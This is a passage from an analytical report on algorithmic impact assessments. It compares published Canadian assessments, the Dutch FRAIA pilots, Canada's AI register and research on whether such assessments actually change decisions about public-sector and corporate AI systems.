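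| HUDERIA | Nobody | Throughout the system's life | Left to the user | Left to the user | None |

Only Canada makes organisations publish the results of every assessment, though it has no fines. A claimant there can read what a department expected its system to do. EU data protection law has substantial fines but lets organisations keep their assessments private, so a claimant usually has to rely on a regulator to request them.

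## What do published assessments contain, and how do they compare?

Canadian departments must publish their algorithmic impact assessments, so outsiders can read what officials wrote about real systems. Two assessments from different departments are useful to compare because both used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire and both cover systems that sort a large number of cases so that officials can concentrate on the ones that need them. One system was rated Level I (little or no impact) and the other Level II (moderate impact).

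### Closing old insurance claims

Canada's employment insurance supports people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, officers may have to recalculate the benefit. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, about 300,000 recalculations come in each year, and the number rose above 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department therefore trained a random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department would close the cases predicted to leave the benefit unchanged, and officers would work on the others.

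The main danger is that the model wrongly predicts "no change" for someone who is owed more, so the case is closed and the money never arrives. The department calls this the worst case, and reports that the model identifies claims with no change "at a rate of 90%". This could mean that 90% of the claims the model marks as unchanged really are, so one closed case in ten is a mistake. It could also mean that the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, in which case we would not know how many closed cases are mistakes. On either reading, nobody can work out how many people would be underpaid, or by how much.

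Most of the other explanations are weaker. The department uses the same paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload to answer six questions, including why it preferred automation to the alternatives, how long the effects of a decision will last, and how the decision will affect people's rights, equality and dignity. It explains the ratings for both health and the environment with a second passage about officers' workload. The ratings may be right (a random forest needs very little electricity), but the department gives no reason to believe them. It also says there are no trade-offs between claimants' interests and the programme's aims, although closing a case without a recalculation saves staff time at some risk to the claimant.

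The safeguards are more convincing. Officers check a random sample of the claims the model marks as unchanged, and if a claimant asks about a file, an officer does the recalculation after all. But claimants have to know to ask, and Level I systems require no public notice. Someone who was underpaid two years ago and assumes the office has dealt with it is unlikely to call.

### Approving work permits

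The Level II document, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, covers two tools for people who apply for a work permit from inside Canada, many of them recent graduates. The tools use rules written by staff, with no machine learning. They sort applications by complexity and, in routine cases, automatically confirm that the applicant is eligible. They cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. An officer still checks whether anything else, such as a security concern, bars the applicant, and makes the final decision.

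The department argues that tools which can only approve people do not themselves cause negative impacts. This is reasonable for applicants in the fast lane but less convincing for everyone else, because an officer who knows the tools have already picked out the easy cases may look at the remaining ones with more suspicion.

IRCC recognises that the sorting could influence officers. It trains them to ignore the groups, and its user manual explains that the groups do not indicate how risky an applicant is. But the quality checks it describes test whether officers agree with the tools' approvals, so they might not reveal a rise in refusals among applicants the tools left for manual review.

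The department identified this danger more clearly in IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, which covers a similar tool for a programme that lets young people from other countries work in Canada. The document summarises a review by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They had no significant concerns, but warned that officers might be less strict with applications that the tool had approved. In its reply, IRCC added the opposite risk, that applications without an automatic approval "could be refused at a higher rate". The outside review had prompted IRCC to record a harm that it never spelled out in the work-permit assessment.

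The work-permit document is also less open than it looks. IRCC describes in some detail where its data come from, including foreign governments and police forces, but keeps the sorting rules secret to protect the immigration system from abuse. Yet it answered "no" when asked whether the algorithm would be a "(trade) secret", and received no risk points for that question. The answer may be correct, since the question seems to be about commercial secrets, but applicants still can't see the rules that sent their case for slower processing.

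### Where the difference in the scores comes from

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance as of May 2024 set the maximum at 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. Against those maximums, the employment insurance model scored 30 points for risk (23.8%) and the work-permit tools 52 (41.3%). For mitigation, the insurance model scored 29 points (63.0%) and the work-permit tools 35 (76.1%), so neither reached the 80% needed for a deduction.

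The 22 extra risk points come from eight questions:

| Question | Insurance model | Work-permit tools |
|---|---|---|
| Is the area under intense public scrutiny, or often in court? | 0 | 3 |
| Are the stakes of the decisions very high? | 0 | 4 |
| Does the system make assessments that require judgement? | 0 | 4 |
| Does it do something that no human would otherwise do? | 0 | 2 |
| Did a different part of the organisation develop it? | 0 | 4 |
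| How long will the effects last? | 1 | 2 |
| How sensitive are the data? | 1 | 3 |
| Does it analyse unstructured data, such as text? | 0 | 2 |

The form also has five questions about how strongly the decision will affect people's rights, their equality and dignity, their health, their finances, and the environment. Both departments chose the lowest grade for all five, so the parts of the form closest to an ethical assessment did not distinguish the two systems. Both also answered that their clients were not "particularly vulnerable", although one department's clients have lost their jobs and the other's need a permit to keep working.

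The answers about judgement are odd, because IRCC answered "yes" for a set of fixed rules, while the employment department answered "no" for a machine learning model that predicts what an officer would find. The employment department could argue that the officer exercises little judgement either, since recalculating a benefit is mostly arithmetic. But that would weaken the case that the directive covers the model at all, because under the Government of Canada's later guide, the directive covers a system only if it assists or replaces human judgement in some way.

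If the department had answered "yes", the model would have scored 34 points, or 27.0%, which is Level II. The department would then have needed a peer review, an analysis of effects on different groups, and a plain-language notice to claimants. People with old claims could have learned from the notice that they might want to ask for a recalculation.

Another pair of answers is hard to reconcile. The employment department states that its algorithm will not be difficult to interpret or explain, which keeps the risk score down, but later, under mitigation, it states that the system cannot produce reasons for its recommendations. The department may have meant that staff can explain in general how a random forest works, but that would not tell a claimant why the model closed her case.

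Both departments also earned points for having a documented process to test their data for bias, and both answered that this information is not public. Readers therefore know that each department has a process, but they can't see the results of any tests.

### Fifteen Dutch pilots

The Dutch government has tried a method that relies much more on discussion. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the interior ministry in 2021. Staff with legal, technical and policy backgrounds meet for about five hours in total, usually over two or three days, to work through four sets of questions, the last on fundamental rights. In the university's version, one participant types the answers into the form where everyone can see them, and the group corrects them until it agrees. The team then weighs the algorithm's expected benefits against its effects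 on rights, so that the organisation can decide whether to use, change or drop it.

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots that the university and a government pool of technology specialists guided in 2023. Eight took place in municipalities, and others at the tax administration, the military police and the education inspectorate. The algorithms ranged from simple business rules to machine learning.

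Sceptical participants were pleasantly surprised, and many valued hearing why colleagues in other jobs had made particular choices. In some pilots the algorithm did not affect any fundamental right, but the discussion revealed ethical problems serious enough that the team had to take the case back to the people responsible. These discoveries are better evidence that the meetings were useful than the participants' enthusiasm is. They also suggest that a form limited to fundamental rights could have missed these problems if the moderators had kept strictly to its questions.

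Participants also found the process slow and some questions unclear or irrelevant. Several organisations could not tell when an answer was good enough. Group sizes ranged from three to twenty, and in some sessions a few people led the discussion while others did not know why they were there. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants and an independent moderator. One outside developer pointed out that many questions were impossible to answer properly at an early stage, much as Johnson and Heidari's students had found.

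Almost all the organisations avoided that difficulty by choosing an algorithm they had already developed or deployed. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about how the method works when a team can still easily change its plans.

The report is also not fully independent, because Utrecht University helped write the evaluation and had also designed the method and guided about half of the pilots. It also offers a course for future moderators. In principle the university does not see the completed forms, so its staff were better placed to judge the meetings than the documents that came out of them.

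### The documents side by side

The Dutch column below covers what the pilot report discloses, since the report contains none of the completed assessments.

| | Insurance model (Level I) | Work-permit tools (Level II) | Dutch pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Description of the system** | Purpose, type of model, three possible outputs, one ambiguous accuracy figure | Purpose, data sources, division of work between tools and officers; rules kept secret | Only the organisation and the policy area |
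| **Affected people named** | Claimants and officers | Applicants, employers and officers | Not disclosed |
| **Harms listed** | An underpaid claimant's case is closed by mistake | Biased rules; officers influenced by the sorting | Not disclosed for individual cases |
| **Ratings** | Lowest grade for all five kinds of effect; 23.8% overall | Lowest grade for all five; 41.3% overall | Teams discussed how severely rights were affected; results not disclosed |
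| **People consulted** | Five groups inside government | Groups inside government, academics, unions, other governments and immigration lawyers | Staff from several professions, sometimes the outside developer |
| **Changes made as a result** | None recorded | None recorded | Follow-up actions in some cases, without details |
| **Who signed** | A senior analyst completed the form; no approval recorded | "Various Stakeholders"; no approval recorded | Not disclosed |
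| **Updates** | None recorded | None recorded in the document | Recommended for all, but not reported |

The most important gap is probably in the row on changes. Both Canadian documents list the department's safeguards, but neither shows whether any of them exist because of the assessment. For example, the form had no place to record whether the employment department planned its random checks from the start or added them after someone filling in the form worried about underpayments.

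The peer review of the youth programme's tool does allow a before-and-after comparison. The reviewers asked IRCC to name who would monitor the tool and to explain how it would keep officers from relying on it too much. IRCC rewrote its monitoring plan to make responsibilities clearer. Under the plan, staff fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week, and a data team produces weekly statistics, which it may produce less often after three months if all goes well. On training, IRCC mostly described existing measures. None of this altered the tool, but someone is now responsible for investigating any rise in refusals among applicants outside the fast lane.

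That review was also limited, because the reviewers worked for another federal department and based their conclusions on documents that IRCC supplied. But they checked the impact assessment as well as the tool.

The consultation row is also disappointing. IRCC spoke to immigration lawyers, who know a lot about what goes wrong for applicants, but does not report what they said. Neither department lists claimants, applicants or groups that represent them among those it consulted. At the time, consultation could earn at most 2 of the 46 mitigation points, so a department lost few points by skipping it. In the Netherlands, some organisations doubted what a citizens' panel would add to a FRAIA session.

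The published study of Copenhagen's emergency-call software contains far more than this, but it took a team of 30, and no government could afford that for every tool that sorts a backlog.

### What Canada has changed in the form

The officials who maintain the questionnaire know about several of these gaps. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposes asking whether people would suffer if the tool was *not* used on them. That question would have made IRCC consider the applicants outside the fast lane. The review also proposes rating the effect on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, a description that closely fits the underpaid insurance claimant.

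The same review proposed that a senior official approve each assessment before publication. By May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance called for the form to name the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, and required departments to approve their assessments. Departments must now also state at what stage they consulted people, whether the consultations raised concerns, and how they will deal with the feedback. These changes should make later assessments more informative, but a department could still paste the same paragraph into six boxes if the official who approves the form does not read it first.

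Timing has been another weak point. IRCC's work-permit assessment mentions a web notice published on the day the tools launched, so IRCC apparently finished the published text after the launch, though it may well have completed an earlier version before then. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive was unclear about when departments had to release their assessments, and that departments relied mostly on ad hoc guidance.

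A modified record on the Government of Canada's portal does not necessarily mean that a department reassessed its tools. The portal shows that IRCC released the work-permit assessment on 25 September 2023 and that the record changed on 22 November 2024. The records of assessments by two other departments changed one day earlier, so routine website work is at least as likely an explanation as a reassessment.

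### Canada's assessments as a group

In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) reports that Canadian agencies had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them about systems at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada. The uses assessed ranged from disability benefits for veterans to identifying air cargo that might contain explosives. Benoit Deshaies, who oversaw the process, told Kaye that the quality of assessments had improved over five years but remained uneven. In the early years, IT departments often completed them alone. He and a colleague thought assessments improved when lawyers and specialists in the relevant policy area took part. Both officials are well placed to know, but they were describing the results of their own programme.

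IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a question from a member of parliament, lists the seven assessments the department had published by then. They concern, among others, people who want to join a spouse in Canada, privately sponsored refugees, visitors, and Ukrainians fleeing the war. All seven systems are rated Level II. The ratings may be accurate, since Level II covers a quarter of the scale and most of these tools sort applications in similar ways. But the level is nearly useless for comparing them, because a tool that scored 27% gets the same level as one that scored 49%.

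IRCC added that nobody had found it or its employees in breach of the directive, and that it had received a perfect compliance score in an internal government review. But a department can comply fully and still publish an assessment that explains very little. The review was part of the government's own management system, and a year later the Secretariat was still looking for ways to "increase and verify" compliance across departments.

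### Why most registered AI systems have no assessment

The federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025 (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register lists 409 systems. This figure and the 22 assessments measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show a large failure to comply.

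They are 15 months apart, and departments have presumably published more assessments since. The directive also applies only to systems that help to make administrative decisions about people or businesses. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed every entry and found many systems that plainly do something else. Some search case law, others detect oil spills, and a chatbot called AgPal Chat tells farmers about government programmes. The government's guide to the directive excludes chatbots that only direct people to official websites, along with spam filters and tools that summarise the news.

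Many other systems are not in use yet, so their final assessments are not due. Das and colleagues classify 44% of the entries as in development and 39%, or about 160 systems, as in production. Some of the systems in production may be exempt, for instance because they date from before April 2020.

The count of assessments also does not correspond exactly to the register, because three of IRCC's first seven assessments, including the one for work permits, concern tools that use no AI. Dividing 22 by 409 therefore gives a percentage with very little meaning.

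This does not show that every department has complied. One registered system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The government's guide lists summaries that help officers decide eligibility as an example of what the directive covers. This system therefore probably needs an assessment if the department acquired it after April 2020 and uses it on real applications. Someone would have to check the register entry by entry to find out whether other assessments are missing. Das and colleagues describe no field for whether a system needs an assessment or has one, and adding it would be an easy improvement.

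Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems are for internal use, but internal systems can still affect the public. Only officers use the employment insurance model, but it affects whether a claimant gets a recalculation. Another internal tool helps border officers pick out high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register.

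The researchers mainly object that the register presents AI as reliable equipment. Entries describe what a system can do and how much time it should save, but seldom how staff learn to use it, when they may overrule it or how often it is wrong. Almost a quarter of the entries do not specify their data. The researchers interpreted the wording of the entries themselves and did not measure how consistently they coded it, so other readers might code some of it differently. Their objection is also partly to the format, since an inventory of 409 systems can hardly explain each one in depth.

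The employment insurance model appears in both the register and a published assessment, so comparing the two shows what an assessment adds. In the passage that Das and colleagues quote, the register describes the model as identifying cases in which "a recalculation will not result in any change". Only the assessment mentions the 90% figure, the random checks and the possibility that someone who is owed money will not get it, so despite its faults it gives critics details they can question.

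The register is still a first version, which officials compiled from existing sources, including impact assessments and replies to parliamentary questions, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. They have promised a second version by the end of 2026. The government's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* calls for the register to include information on how developers trained each model and what departments do about bias.

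### Who can use these documents?

An insurance claimant is unlikely to look for a 20-page form on a government data portal, and one who did would have to read past the same paragraph several times to find the sentence about underpayments. Such documents can be more useful to specialists. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that IRCC's assessments were his main public source on the automated systems that affect his clients.

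The attachment that impressed him most was IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus*, which the department also published for the youth programme's tool. It examines how the tool may affect people differently according to characteristics such as gender and age. Lawyers had asked for such analyses before, with little success. They learned from this one that an applicant's travel history, country of origin and any request for a medical examination could influence how the tool sorted the application. Unlike the phrase "little to no impact", this information lets a lawyer warn a client that the case may take longer, or compare outcomes for applicants from different countries.

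IRCC had done less for the work-permit tools. It received a point for analysing the data in this way but did not publish the analysis, and elsewhere in the form it wrote that the tools themselves "will also undergo" such an analysis. Departments would probably make their assessments more useful to outsiders by publishing the evidence behind their answers than by adding questions.

### What the published documents leave out

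Published impact assessments are an unusual sample. Canada's come from one national government, whose own rules require publication, and nearly half of the 22 came from a single department. In the Dutch pilots, by contrast, every organisation volunteered, so those that saw no point in the exercise or had something to hide are missing. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made the feedback more favourable and the algorithms less controversial. The organisers originally invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and they struggled to fill the places even after opening the pilots to other public bodies.

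Companies are even harder to judge. Ashar, Ginena and colleagues carried out 107 assessments with staff who build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at one large online company, nearly five times as many as the whole Canadian government had published by August 2024. Their article, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, is about the difficulties that practitioners faced, which is valuable to anyone who wants to run such a programme. But users of the company's service would need the assessments themselves to find out how the staff expected a particular system to affect them.

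Publication may also change what people write. Straatman and colleagues advise organisations to decide in advance whether citizens will read the completed form, because this affects how much explanation and confidential detail it should contain. An official who expects journalists to read an assessment may explain the system more clearly but be less willing to write that it could leave people without money they are owed. Unpublished assessments could therefore be franker than published ones, or much sloppier, and researchers would need access to both kinds to find out.

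If a Canadian team fills in the form during design, finds a serious problem and abandons the project, there is no final version to publish. The published sample may therefore also be missing some of the assessments that did the most good, which makes it harder to judge whether assessments work.

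## Who can stop a system, and do assessments change decisions?

Whether an assessment changes a decision depends on what the assessors find and on who has to act on their findings. Neither of the two Canadian assessments records any change made because of it, perhaps because nobody found anything that needed changing. But even if an official had written on the form that the insurance model would leave thousands of people underpaid, the department could have published that sentence and launched the model anyway, as long as it met the safeguards for its impact level.

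### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that people have to negotiate which measurable impacts will stand in for harms. An eviction, for example, becomes an "impact" only when a benefits office and its overseers agree to count evictions and to hold the office accountable for the number. The people who suffer the most tend to have the least influence over this choice, and those with the most influence often prefer figures that are easy to collect, such as error rates.

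Older kinds of assessment also measure impacts but not the harms they cause. Environmental assessors, for example, measure pollutants in a river, but not the illnesses the water causes or the crops it makes inedible.

In 2018 Facebook had a consulting firm, Business for Social Responsibility, assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the United Nations' guidelines and found that Facebook might affect the right to security by failing to remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not mention the refugee crisis and referred to genocide only twice, both times in connection with something helpful that Facebook had done or could do.

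To tell whether an assessment covered the right harms, people would need a complete list of harms to compare it with, but producing that list is the purpose of the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circular problem the "assessor's regress" and don't think a better method can solve it. People have to agree that the list is good enough for now, and they must include some who know the system, some who live with its effects and some with the authority to demand changes. No single group meets all three requirements. Affected people know the harms but can't see the code, and the company that knows the design would be judging itself.

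### Why a forum needs power

Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment holds people to account only if it goes to an **accountability forum**, a body that can question those responsible for a system, judge their answers and impose consequences. For example, a council committee is a forum if it can summon the head of the benefits office, read the assessment and withhold money for the tool. Posting the assessment on a web page may help a forum do its work but does not create one.

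Under US environmental law, a developer proposes a project and a public agency can demand changes to it. In human rights and privacy assessments, the organisation often fills both roles. Metcalf and colleagues warn that this leads to what Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh call "legal endogeneity", in which organisations decide for themselves what a vague law requires. If a law requires firms to "assess impacts", for example, one firm may decide that a two-page checklist is enough. If others copy it, that checklist may become the accepted form of assessment within a few years.

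Outsiders without formal power can sometimes change a product, as Metcalf and colleagues' examples show. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial facial analysis systems, which were least accurate for women with dark skin. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji found that the systems in the first study were significantly less biased than comparable systems it had not covered. The comparison group makes this better evidence than most in this field. But the researchers tested products that were already on sale, and the companies chose to respond, whereas a forum matters most when a company would rather not.

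### What firms do with a duty to assess

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021), Andrew Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, considers what would happen if the law required private firms to assess their own systems. He argues that such a law should make firms think about social effects early, while the design is still easy to change, and leave a record of their decisions and tests that regulators and legislators can learn from.

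Only the firm knows its system well enough to assess it, so the law has to leave it some discretion. But managers want to launch, and lawyers want to avoid creating evidence for a lawsuit. An engineer's note that hiring software "will probably reject people who stammer" might reach the regulator as "the team considered accessibility". The firm would have complied without rethinking the product, and the regulator would have learned very little.

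Selbst expects these pressures to damage the first aim more than the second, because records can be useful even if compliance is patchy. Suppose 100 firms sell hiring software and 60 of them file fairly honest assessments. A regulator could see that hardly any of them test the software on people with speech impairments, then write a rule requiring such tests. But the other 40 firms may well have the worst products, so the regulator's picture would be too favourable.

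Hiring outside assessors would not necessarily help, because they depend on the firms for business and so have a reason to be accommodating. Selbst puts more hope in gradual cultural change and in rules that fit the way engineers already document and test their work. This is sensible, since engineers tend to do paperwork badly when they consider it pointless. But a rule that fits a firm's routines is also easier to turn into a formality, which is what Metcalf and colleagues fear.

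### Four ways to divide the power

Who assesses a system, who reviews the assessment and who can refuse to let the project continue vary a good deal:

| Arrangement | Who assesses | Who reviews | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's template | The product team | Other people in the company | The company |
| The Ada Lovelace Institute's design for NHS scans | The applicant, with comments from patients and the public | A data access committee | The committee, by withholding the data |
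| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The researchers | A panel of academics | The funding programme, on the panel's advice |
| San José's camera pilot | A research institute, with community organisations | City staff | The city |

Product teams using Microsoft's template describe the intended uses, the people affected and the possible harms early in the design, and colleagues review their answers. Uses that the company classes as sensitive go to a central office for closer review. Such a process can cover many products and reach engineers before they have written much code. The central office may also be a real obstacle for product managers, but outsiders can't easily tell how often it rejects a use, and nobody outside the company can overrule its approvals.

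Ashar and colleagues also carried out their 107 assessments inside a company. They sorted practitioners' concerns into three categories and concluded that an assessment should be a flexible tool that adapts to the people who use it, rather than a checklist or an attempt to document everything that could go wrong. This supports Selbst's view that the process needs willing engineers. Metcalf and colleagues might reply that a tool shaped by engineers' needs could end up serving the company's customers less well. The number of assessments measures how much work the researchers did, so it can't be used to judge how many systems the company changed.

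The Ada Lovelace Institute designed an assessment process for a proposed national collection of medical scans from the National Health Service (NHS), which developers could use to train and test AI. To get access, a developer would have to write an assessment, discuss it with patients and members of the public, and revise it. A committee would then decide whether to release the scans, and the assessment would be published. The committee would have leverage because good medical data are scarce, and it would decide before the product existed. But it could not stop a company that already had enough scans from another source. The design sets out the committee's powers but is not evidence of how often it would refuse access.

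### Stanford's condition for funding

Stanford University has for several years applied a similar idea to research funding instead of data. Researchers who apply to one of its AI funding programmes must write at least a page about the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. The programme picks the projects it wants to fund, and a panel from fields such as medicine, philosophy and computer science then reviews the statements. The programme releases no money until the panel has finished. The panel can advise against a project, but the programme makes the final decision.

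*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), written by the people who set up the review, describes its first year. Some early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began to require specific design decisions as well. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a response, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the small projects, it raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

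For example, one team wanted to build AI tutors that would keep students engaged for as long as possible. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to focus on the students who were easiest to keep engaged and neglect those most likely to drop out. It also asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers. The team promised to consult experts on educational equality throughout the project and to design the system for use with a teacher in the room.

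The panel accepted a weaker commitment from a team that wanted to detect stress at work. The obvious danger was that employers would use the technology to watch their staff, but the researchers mostly replied by explaining how they would protect their own data. They eventually promised to describe the system's privacy features in every paper they published. That might influence other researchers, but it would hardly stop an employer who wanted to leave those features out.

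Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% of the respondents said the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the confidence interval Stanford University gives is wide, from 37% to 77%. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without a request for changes would do so only if required.

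Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something specific they had changed because of the review, including one who had rethought the main research question to put privacy first. Six expected the review to influence their work later. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected.

Bernstein and colleagues admit that they don't know how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and that some had applied to the programme because of the review. They also had no comparison group. The four specific changes are probably real, since people can usually tell when they have rewritten a plan. The 58% figure is less reliable, because "influenced" is vague and the respondents had just received a grant.

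The panel's support for all 41 proposals could mean that it was too lenient, or that researchers who needed the money fixed their plans before it had to refuse. Comparing the plans from before and after the review could settle this. By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation published by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). The panel informs the funder if it thinks a project's risks outweigh its benefits even with precautions, but the letter does not give the number of such cases.

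### When reviewers lose their leverage

At AI conferences, reviewers can also raise ethical objections, but only after the researchers have done most of the work. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, examined what happened to papers with such objections after one large conference had rejected them or their authors had withdrawn them. They found 446 that the authors later made public again in a new version, and compared the two versions by hand:

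| What the authors changed in response to the objection | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The researchers also read the full review history of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected their papers. In most of these cases only one reviewer had raised the ethical problem, so authors could reasonably hope that the next conference's reviewers would not notice it.

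The 17% could understate influence, because the sample excludes authors who gave up a project after an objection, or overstate it, because some authors would have improved their methods anyway. Nishi and colleagues didn't compare these papers with papers that had received no ethical objection. The 17% also can't be compared with Stanford's 58%, since one figure comes from comparing texts and the other from asking people. But authors who withdraw a concession as soon as it stops being useful are good evidence that leverage affects what authors do. Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier objections when they resubmit a paper, so that the objections aren't lost after a rejection.

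### San José's cameras

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether AI could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove through one district. Companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes and illegally dumped rubbish, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

The city's privacy office worked with the research institute Data & Society to ask community organisations about the pilot before any wider use. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the software to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing. Some questioned whether the city was doing enough about the high rents that had forced people to live in their cars, an issue that a test of the software's accuracy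 would not have raised.

During this work, the *Guardian* revealed the pilot on its front page, and the public reacted fiercely. The city then dropped tents and lived-in vehicles from its aims and concentrated on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

Young and Kneese give most of the credit to the newspaper, which had raised many of the same concerns as the residents. Their account is more believable because both work on Data & Society's assessments and had an incentive to claim the success. The assessment may still have influenced what the city did next. After the embarrassment, the city could have cancelled the pilot or waited for the criticism to fade, but it already had a list of things that residents wanted the cameras to find. Emails or minutes from before the article might show whether staff were already planning the change.

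It is also unclear how complete the change was. *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025), a local television report from September 2025, still listed lived-in vehicles among the things the city was using AI to keep off its roads, though the reporter may have relied on an old description. *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025), a summary published that December, describes a test of software that detects road hazards such as potholes. More recently, a city fellow wrote in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes* that San José was planning to ask residents across the city what the cameras should look for.

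Data & Society ran two other pilots, one with a service for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and one with a wellness company in San Francisco. Participants without technical training foresaw that a system might retraumatise survivors and that people might come to depend on a wellness chatbot. *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which summarises all three pilots, warns that such assessments risk becoming symbolic if nobody has committed to act on the findings.

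This work produced a fairly cheap method. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends two 90-minute sessions with each community group, the first to explain AI and the second to discuss the system. It says organisers should provide interpreters, childcare and gift cards, and publish a report afterwards. It also recommends starting while the problem is still being defined, although it has advice for systems already in use. The agency still makes the decision after hearing from residents.

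### What older assessments changed

Governments have assessed policies for much longer than they have assessed AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments* reviews research on five kinds of policy assessment, mainly in Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Sweden and Wales. It shows how hard it is to tell whether these assessments work. Much of the research is old, and academics find it easier to criticise assessments than to praise them.

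A common complaint is that assessments come too late. British assessments of new regulations from 2005 to 2007 often lacked a systematic comparison of options, which suggests that officials had already chosen one. Dutch officials also tended to complete their assessments late, when they had little room to consider alternatives. Other assessments were perfunctory. Sweden produced almost 10,000 regulatory assessments in five years, most only a few sentences long.

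A study of health impact assessments offers a useful way to think about influence. It asks whether the decision changed, and whether the decision-makers properly considered the health effects:

| | The decision changed | The decision did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **They considered the effects** | Direct influence | General influence, such as greater awareness or published reasons for rejecting the advice |
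| **They did not** | Opportunistic: they would have made the change anyway | None |

Counting changes in the "opportunistic" box can overstate an assessment's influence. For example, if the benefits office had already decided to keep paying people during checks because stopping payments was too much work, the assessors could recommend the same thing and appear to have succeeded.

Studies differ widely on whether health impact assessments change decisions. One examined 135 assessments worldwide and found little evidence that planners had taken up their findings. Another found that 65% of 47 assessments in Australia and New Zealand had led directly to changes. In a survey of people who wrote such assessments, 94% of 45 respondents thought their work had made a difference, but people are not the best judges of their own influence. In a further study of 17 cases, all but one assessment had some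 effect, counting opportunistic effects, but none led anyone to cancel a plan. The researchers took this as a sign that health impact assessments are meant to inform decisions rather than block them.

A study of 31 regulatory assessments in Britain and the EU found that officials used 13 to understand the issue better, used 13 for political purposes such as handling a conflict, and treated 16 as a formality. Some assessments fell into more than one category.

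Environmental disputes in the United States had more dramatic results, with communities obtaining a remedy in 33 of 50 cases, such as an end to construction, a major clean-up or substantial compensation. But the Scottish Government also cites research showing that state agencies paid more attention to communities where campaign groups were active. As in San José, it is hard to separate the effect of an analysis from the effect of public pressure.

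### Has an assessment ever stopped an AI system?

Amsterdam gave up Smart Check after a live pilot produced biased results, and New Orleans ended its arrangement with Palantir after the public found out about it. Neither is a clear case of officials reading an ethical assessment and deciding not to go ahead.

Clearer cases may exist among projects that teams dropped before publishing anything. The evidence that assessments lead to smaller changes is stronger, since a researcher at Stanford could describe how her plan had changed and why. But nobody knows what similar researchers would have done without a review. A funding programme could find out by having the panel comment on a random half of its proposals at the start and on the rest a year later. People who did not know which proposals had received comments first could then compare the plans.

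### Do assessments give cover to decisions already taken?

Critics suspect that many organisations want an assessment mainly for appearances. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) call the wider concern "ethicswashing", in which an organisation proclaims principles without changing what it does. They examined 24 schemes that label AI as trustworthy and found that the schemes focus mostly on testing and monitoring, and much less on planning and data collection. A firm that seeks such a label has usually built the product already.

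An assessment ordered after the decision has been made can be worse than none. Suppose the manager of a benefits office signs a contract for a ranking tool and then orders an assessment, which grades the risk to claimants as "medium". If a family later loses its home, he can say that experts examined the tool and found the risk acceptable. Without the assessment, he would have to defend the decision himself. Susan Owens and colleagues, whom the Scottish Government quotes, similarly complained in 2004 that in policy assessments "ethical and political choices masquerade as technical judgments".

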